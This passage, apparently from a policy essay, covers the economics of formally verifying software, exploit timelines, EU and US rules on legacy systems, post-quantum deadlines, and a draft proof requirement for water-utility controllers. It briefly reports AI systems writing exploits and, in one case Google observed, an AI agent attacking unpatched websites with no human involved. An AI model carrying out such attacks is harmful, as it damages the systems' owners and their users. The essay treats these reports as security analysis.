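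Guarantees also won't become affordable for every system at once. From limited data on older projects, astrangeattractor estimates that the work of proving a program correct grows with the square of its length. A program ten times as long would take 100 times as much work. If the cost of proof halves every year, the longer program would become affordable to prove nearly seven years after the shorter one.

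### How quickly attackers use a flaw

In the model, attackers are equally dangerous every year, but real attackers have been getting faster. Mandiant found that the first attack came, on average, 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

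The average time from patch to attack can be minus seven days even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and two others 9 and 30 days after theirs, the average is minus seven, but two of the three owners had time to act. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that about 29 per cent of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024. VulnCheck later reported that the share fell to 23.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, but the median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

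The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the same trend, shows a much steeper drop in exploit time, from nearly a year in 2021 to about a day in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*, 2026). The site counts only flaws that somebody has exploited. A 2026 flaw that attackers first use in 2028 isn't in the data yet, so the recent figures will probably rise as such flaws are added.

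AI can't explain the whole trend. Ezra and Zhang, who write for an investment firm, point out that professional groups were already attacking flaws that had no patch yet before AI agents existed. They think AI mainly lets more people attack that quickly. They cite a 2017 RAND study in which professionals took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. In 2026 a security researcher using a language model produced one from a published fix in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. That was a single case, and the researcher was very experienced.

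Exploiting software flaws has also become cheaper. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Anthropic used AI to turn a known flaw in the Linux kernel into an exploit that gave full control of the computer, in under a day and for less than $2,000. Finding a flaw to exploit still cost a few thousand dollars more, and the flaw might not be serious.

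In November, Google reported the first case it had seen of an AI system finding flaws and attacking websites with no human involved. The system worked from published fixes and attacked sites that hadn't installed them. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) adds that the AI tools attackers now use leave traces that make them easier to catch. Many AI-written exploits don't work, and after two PHP fixes in October, security teams had to test hundreds of useless ones.

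Faster attacks make a guarantee more valuable once it is in place, because a proof that rules out a kind of flaw protects the owner before anyone discovers the flaw or writes a patch. They also make delay more harmful. If the yearly chance of permanent damage in the model is 1 per cent until year 5 and 3 per cent after that, early guarantees with retrofit leave about 18 cases of permanent damage and late ones about 36. The five-year delay doubles the number of cases, compared with a 70 per cent increase under the model's earlier assumptions.

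### Where the harm is concentrated

Counting unverified systems doesn't measure risk, however, because attackers ignore most flaws. Google saw them use only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026). VulnCheck, which counts more sources and includes older flaws, put the ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws at 1.4 per cent for the first half of the year. AI-discovered flaws were no more dangerous by this measure, since attackers had used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 per cent.

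The number of exploited flaws is still rising. Google counted 141 in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But attackers concentrate on certain targets. Software for managing websites accounted for a third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list.

The model wrongly treats every unverified system as equally dangerous. Suppose that 10 of the first 100 systems account for 80 per cent of the expected harm. Retrofitting only those 10 would reduce the expected harm by 80 per cent, while retrofitting the other 90 would reduce it by only 20 per cent. A society could therefore retrofit most of its systems and still face most of the original expected harm.

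The retrofit rate that matters is therefore the one for the most dangerous systems. It could be higher than average if owners start with those systems, or close to zero if those systems are old devices that nobody can update. In October 2026 a cyberattack hit refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. According to Hindustan Times, Danfoss, which makes the controllers, said most of the systems that failed were older models that no longer received patches.

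Google's 0.23 per cent can also make the danger look smaller than it is, because it is a share of flaws, not of systems. Ezra and Zhang report that one attacker used AI agents and just two flaws in a print-management program to break into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

Ezra and Zhang also argue that many small organisations escaped hands-on attacks because they weren't worth a skilled person's time. If a break-in takes $5,000 of an attacker's labour and a small clinic would yield $1,000, the attacker leaves the clinic alone. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the clinic becomes worth attacking, even though its software hasn't changed. Systems that add little to the risk today may therefore add much more later. Ezra and Zhang expect outbreaks like WannaCry, which would hit hardest where owners can't update quickly, but they don't expect the power grid to fail.

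An owner with money for only a few retrofits should start with the systems where a single break-in would do lasting damage. If somebody copies a bank's customer records, for example, a later retrofit won't make them private again. A scanner that crashes twice a year can wait if necessary, since each year of delay does about as much harm as the last.

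## Requiring verified components before systems are fixed in place

A bank that insists on a database that has been proved correct before buying one avoids the cost of a retrofit. It has to do this within the window, which is the period when requiring a guarantee costs much less than it will after deployment. "Much less" can reasonably be taken as less than a third of the later cost.

### What opens and closes the window

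Suppose a water company is ordering controllers for 200 pumping stations and wants a proof about one component. The costs here are invented:

| When the company asks | What it has to pay for | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing the contract | The proof | $0.3 million |
| After certification | The proof and a second approval | $0.7 million |
| After installation | Those, plus a visit to every station | $1.7 million |
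| After other systems depend on the controllers | Those, plus changes to the other systems | $2.5 million |

A third of $2.5 million is about $0.83 million, so the window lasts through certification and closes at installation. Certification adds to the cost because the certifier approved one exact version, and a change may need another review. The cost also rises as other software, such as the alarm system, comes to rely on undocumented details of the controllers' behaviour.

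The proof costs $0.3 million in every row. If AI made it free, the late guarantee would still cost $2.2 million. But asking early saves such a large share of the total because the proof is cheap. If the same proof had cost $6 million, an early guarantee would have cost $6 million and a late one $8.2 million, so the company would have gained relatively little by asking early.

With each purchase, a company has a chance to require verified components, but it may have only a few months between writing the requirements and signing the contract. If it replaces its controllers every 20 years, its next chance comes 20 years later.

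A law requiring verification can leave unverified systems entrenched, even if verification gets no more expensive. If the law exempts everything already in use, owners of existing systems have no legal reason to pay for verification, and suppliers have a reason to sell as many unverified systems as they can before it takes effect.

### How two European laws treat existing systems

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Manufacturers that break the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, but Article 69 exempts products already on the market by then unless they are substantially modified afterwards. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents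 and flaws that attackers are using, even in older products.

The exemption is narrower for hardware than for software. Each unit of a controller counts separately, so a manufacturer can't keep selling a 2026 design in 2028 without meeting the requirements, though it may not have to redesign anything if a risk assessment shows that the existing protections are good enough. For software, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that under guidance the European Commission adopted in July 2026, later downloads of the same version don't count as placing a new product on the market. A program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unchanged for years. The guidance isn't legally binding, so a court could disagree.

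Ordinary security fixes don't end the exemption, which is sensible because manufacturers might otherwise hesitate to release them. New features can end it if they increase the risk. Orrick explains that even then, the manufacturer doesn't have to bring an entire older product up to standard.

The rules on spare parts are less helpful because they exempt exact copies of the original part but treat a different part as a separate product that has to meet the requirements. A supplier that copies a flawed component from 2005 therefore has fewer requirements to meet than one that offers a verified replacement.

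The AI Act has a broader exemption. It has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety parts in regulated products. After a July 2026 amendment, these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under Article 111, a supplier that has sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

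The rules for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, so the amendment gave suppliers another 16 months to put exempt systems on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of delay and exemption "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU.

Neither law requires a mathematical proof, but a later law that did would probably treat existing systems similarly. Lawmakers have decent reasons for this, since owners bought those systems in good faith and retrofits can be very expensive.

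Exempting existing products can discourage vendors from improving them. Suppose adding features to an exempt controller would earn a vendor $1.5 million but end the exemption, and compliance would then cost $2 million. The vendor would leave the controller unchanged. If the law covered the old controller too, a vendor that wanted to keep selling it would have to spend the $2 million anyway, so it would add the features.

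From the 1970s, for example, the US Clean Air Act set stricter limits for new power stations than for existing ones, and economists later found evidence that this kept old, dirty plants running longer.

Commercial AI systems may lose their exemption sooner because suppliers often replace the models inside them. This depends on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change in design. An employer that screens applicants with the same open model on its own server for ten years could keep the exemption throughout.

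### Roadmaps to memory safety

The mildest measure to take before systems are fixed in place is to ask suppliers for a plan. In December 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) joined the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries in asking software makers to publish roadmaps to memory safety. A roadmap should include dated phases, a date for using memory-safe languages in new systems, staff training and a plan for outside libraries, according to Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities*.

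CISA and the FBI added a deadline to the request in October 2024. Their guidance described it as "dangerous" for makers of products in unsafe languages not to have published a roadmap by 1 January 2026, but exempted products whose support would end before 2030. It also described starting a new product line in C or C++ for critical infrastructure as "dangerous" when a safe language was readily available.

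Headlines such as TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* made this sound stricter than it was. The agencies wanted companies to have a plan by that date, show that it would reduce memory flaws, and make a "reasonable effort" to follow it. CISA (2025) also confirmed that the guidance was voluntary when it announced a revised edition. The version of *Product Security Bad Practices* now on CISA's website has the same warning about roadmaps, but the warning no longer includes a date. Some companies have reported progress, but CISA hasn't published a list of who met the deadline, and compliance seems to have been uneven.

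A published roadmap still helps a buyer compare vendors. A water company choosing between two similar controllers, for example, can consider that only one vendor has set a date for moving its network code out of C.

### Requiring a safe language or requiring a proof

The agencies asked for memory-safe languages, which are much easier to require than proofs because an inspector can see what language a program is in and nobody has to write a specification. But a program written in Python, Java or Ruby, which are all on the NSA's list of memory-safe languages, can still do the wrong thing, such as opening the wrong valve.

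A language rule can also exclude good software. HACL*, the cryptographic library in Firefox and Python, consists mostly of C code that its developers proved memory-safe. The seL4 kernel is also written in C. A blanket ban on C would exclude both while accepting an untested Python script. A better rule would require memory safety itself and let the supplier show it through either the language or a proof.

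The White House came close to this view in a February 2024 report on memory safety from its Office of the National Cyber Director. The report recommended memory-safe languages, but also hardware protection and formal methods, partly because some systems, including spacecraft, can't easily do without C. Industry was not required to follow these recommendations. DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024) cited the office's call when the agency launched its programme for translating C into Rust.

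### Procurement, liability and certification

A buyer can require a proof in the contract, without any new law. The timing also works well, since the buyer has to decide before anything is installed. The difficulty is bargaining power. A utility with 200 pumping stations may get what it asks for, but one with five probably won't unless it buys jointly with others.

The US government, the largest software buyer, has been moving away from setting the same requirements for suppliers across agencies. From 2022 it required suppliers to sign a form stating that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask for. The form covered only how suppliers worked, but the government could have added a requirement for proofs about the software itself.

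Liability instead makes suppliers pay for harm to other people. In an earlier example, a water company refused a worthwhile replacement because $0.6 million a year of the damage fell on its customers. A supplier that had to compensate those customers would have a reason to spend money preventing the failures.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, but it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it too excludes older ones. People can claim for injury, damage to private property and lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They can't claim for a day without water, and the utility can't use the directive to recover its own losses, so most of the $0.6 million might remain unpaid.

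Cheap verification could make this kind of liability stricter over time. In many member states, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence is harder to make if an AI agent could have found the flaw for a few thousand dollars.

The United States has no comparable federal law for software. Livesay (2025) reported in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* that some stakeholders saw the agencies' guide as a possible starting point for such a law. Even voluntary advice can matter in court, because a judge may ask why a supplier ignored it.

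Certifiers can encourage manufacturers to use formal proofs without requiring them. The aviation standard DO-333, published in 2011, describes how manufacturers can use proofs as evidence in place of some of the tests and reviews that certification would otherwise require. Airbus had already replaced some low-level tests with proofs in software for the A380. If a $0.3 million proof saves a manufacturer $0.4 million of testing, the manufacturer will choose the proof even if no rule requires it.

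The Common Criteria, the international security standard, give less credit for proofs about code. The highest of their seven levels requires a formal treatment of the design but no proof that the code matches it, so a supplier that provides one earns no higher level. Few products reach the top levels, because certification is expensive and few customers ask for it.

### Who has proposed a mandate

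No government seems to require a proof for ordinary commercial software, but the European Commission has a power that could develop into such a requirement. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, firewalls and hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) always need an outside assessment. The Commission can make security certification compulsory for an even narrower group of products, including smart meter gateways, according to Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act*. It would first have to assess the effect on the market, and a suitable scheme would have to exist. The available scheme builds on the Common Criteria, and a product can reach the scheme's highest assurance level without a proof of the code.

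Tegmark and Omohundro went much further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), proposing hardware that would act only after receiving a proof that the action met rules set by people. For a dangerous machine such as a DNA synthesiser, this would be stricter than a legal mandate, because the machine wouldn't work without the proof. But somebody would still have to require the hardware before laboratories bought machines without it.

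Galois wants the industry to start by verifying the components where proof would be most valuable, such as memory isolation and access control, but it hasn't asked for a legal mandate. The company describes a proof as "the last patch you need", which is too optimistic given how many bugs have turned up at the boundaries of proved components.

astrangeattractor recommends that funders choose widely used projects of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to use the result. The candidates include the database SQLite, with 156,000 lines, and KVM, a hypervisor in the Linux kernel, with 150,000. KVM would be a particularly good choice for a mandate because it separates different customers' programs on many cloud computers, so it is a chokepoint.

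Requiring verified components could be premature when the components are large. astrangeattractor estimates that proving 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years even if AI made the work ten times faster. That estimate extrapolates from seL4 alone, and the recent xv6 proof went much faster. But xv6 is less than a twentieth of KVM's size, so a regulator can't tell whether a proof of KVM would take two years or twenty.

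### The deadline for post-quantum cryptography

Governments are already using deadlines to replace software with vulnerable cryptography before harm occurs. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that protects most internet connections. Although nobody has built one, attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have such a machine, so a late replacement can't protect data they have already copied.

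The main American dates are:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | The White House sets a goal of moving most federal systems to new methods by 2035 |
| May 2023 | Agencies owe their first inventories of vulnerable systems |
| August 2024 | The standards agency NIST publishes the first three new standards |
| January 2027 | New equipment for national security systems generally has to use the new methods |
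| After 2030 | NIST's draft plan discourages the most common old methods |
| After 2035 | The same plan bans them |

Agencies have to update their inventories every year. In 2024 the White House used them to estimate that the change would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. Part of that money will go on replacing systems that can't accept the new methods. No equivalent inventory exists for proofs. Most utilities probably couldn't list every component that can send a command to a pump, and they would need that list before deciding what to prove.

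The purchase date is eight years before the final one, which is the right order because an agency that buys compliant equipment in 2027 won't have to replace it in 2035. US agencies have also asked commercial suppliers to use approved post-quantum methods in their revised guidance on bad practices, as SC Media's *Updated federal security guidance for software vendors issued* reported.

Post-quantum cryptography has spread quickly where a few companies control both ends of a connection. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, used a post-quantum method to agree on keys. Browser makers and cloud providers had added it through updates, and hardly any users noticed. The change has been much slower for old devices and for the digital signatures that confirm a website's identity.

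The post-quantum precedent is encouraging, but it makes requiring proofs look easier than it would be. Everybody can adopt the same few algorithms, whereas every kind of controller needs its own specification. The White House announced its post-quantum goal two years before the standards were ready, and the goal survived. The European Union also set dates in the AI Act before the standards were ready, but they came so late that it postponed the rules. The post-quantum goal may have survived because it was 13 years away, while suppliers of high-risk AI had only two years between the Act taking effect and the first date for its rules. Governments can always put off the deadline because, unlike the year-2000 repair, neither project has a date on which the failures will start.

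### Objections to requiring proofs

Suppliers could satisfy a badly written rule by proving something useless. For example, a filter that blocks every command will never pass on a dangerous one. The rule therefore has to specify what the component must do as well as what it must not do. A reviewer can also plant known faults in a copy of the program and check that the proof fails, as DeepMind's researchers did with two old bugs in Signal's library. That should expose most empty proofs, though a specification can still omit a danger that nobody thought of.

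There may also be too few people to do the work. In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono (2025) described a shortage of qualified specialists but expected automation to make up for it soon. He now seems right about writing proofs, but people still have to read the specifications, so more specifications require more reviewers. If a rule covered 500 products and each took one person two weeks to review, the reviews would occupy about 22 people for a year. A country could manage that, but it couldn't review every program on the market this way.

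Large vendors would have an advantage because a proof costs the same however many units they sell. A $300,000 proof adds $30 to the price of each controller if the vendor sells 10,000, but $1,000 if it sells 300. This could drive out small vendors and leave utilities more dependent on the large ones, which would then be harder to replace. Shared components would help, since ten small vendors could use the same proved filter.

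Somebody has to pay for verification. astrangeattractor points out that everyone benefits from verifying a widely used open-source library, while most of the cost falls on its maintainers. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids making this worse by generally excluding software given away without commercial purpose from its product rules, and by not fining the organisations that look after open-source projects. A proof mandate could do the same and put the duty on companies that sell products containing the library. Those companies, or a government, would then have a reason to fund a shared proof.

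Rules could also lock in today's tools. Proof tools still use dozens of incompatible descriptions of C, which Galois wants to converge on shared foundations. A regulator that chose one description in 2027 could keep it in use long after a better one appeared. The law can instead name the property that software must be proved to have and leave the choice of tools to a technical standard that experts revise every few years, but this works only if they write the standard on time.

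Finally, a proof requirement could delay useful upgrades. If a vendor had to finish a new proof before releasing an urgent security fix, attackers would have longer to use the flaw. A proof rule could draw on the Cyber Resilience Act's approach to security fixes and let vendors release the fix first and repair the proof afterwards. The rule would need a deadline for the repair, or the proof would gradually fall behind the program people were running.

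### A draft rule for a water utility's controller

These points are easier to judge in a specific rule. Suppose a regulator wants to stop anyone, including an AI agent or an intruder, from damaging a water supply through the controllers in its pumping stations. It could write:

| Part of the rule | Draft |
|---|---|
| Component | The filter that checks every command before it reaches a pump or chemical doser |
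| Property | Whatever messages arrive, and in whatever order, the filter never starts a pump while the supply tank reads below its minimum or sets a chemical dose above the legal limit. It passes on every other valid command within 50 milliseconds |
| Assumptions | The sensors are accurate, the processor behaves as its published model describes, the engineers entered the right limits, and commands can't reach the equipment any other way |
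| Evidence | A public specification, a proof of the exact installed program that an independent checker accepts, a failed proof for each of five planted faults, and an inspection of the wiring |
| Date | Contracts signed from 1 January 2029 |
| Exemption | Existing controllers until 1 January 2039, and security fixes for 90 days |

The rule covers one small program, so the vendor can keep or later change the rest of the controller's software, including its reporting tools and any AI model that plans the pumping.

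The 50-millisecond requirement rules out a filter that blocks everything, but it also makes the proof harder because the vendor needs a model of how long the processor takes. A regulator that found the timing proof too expensive could instead require a proof that the filter always responds eventually, and use ordinary tests for the timing.

The rule is most likely to fail because one of its assumptions is false. An intruder who falsifies the tank reading can make the filter start a pump that should stay off. A float switch wired directly to the pump would prevent this and cost far less than extending the proof to the sensors. The wiring inspection is included because a forgotten maintenance cable would let an intruder bypass the filter.

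The biggest difference from the European laws is that the exemption for existing controllers ends on a fixed date, even if nobody modifies them. If controllers last 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, utilities will replace half of them by 2039 anyway. The final date therefore affects only the other half, whose owners will have had at least ten years' notice.

Some owners will still ask for more time. A small utility might have a controller that works, no money for a new one and no vendor willing to fit the filter. The regulator could grant a three-year waiver on condition that the utility disconnects the controller from outside networks and sends an operator to the station to change settings. These conditions would cost the utility money every week, so it would have a reason not to keep renewing the waiver.
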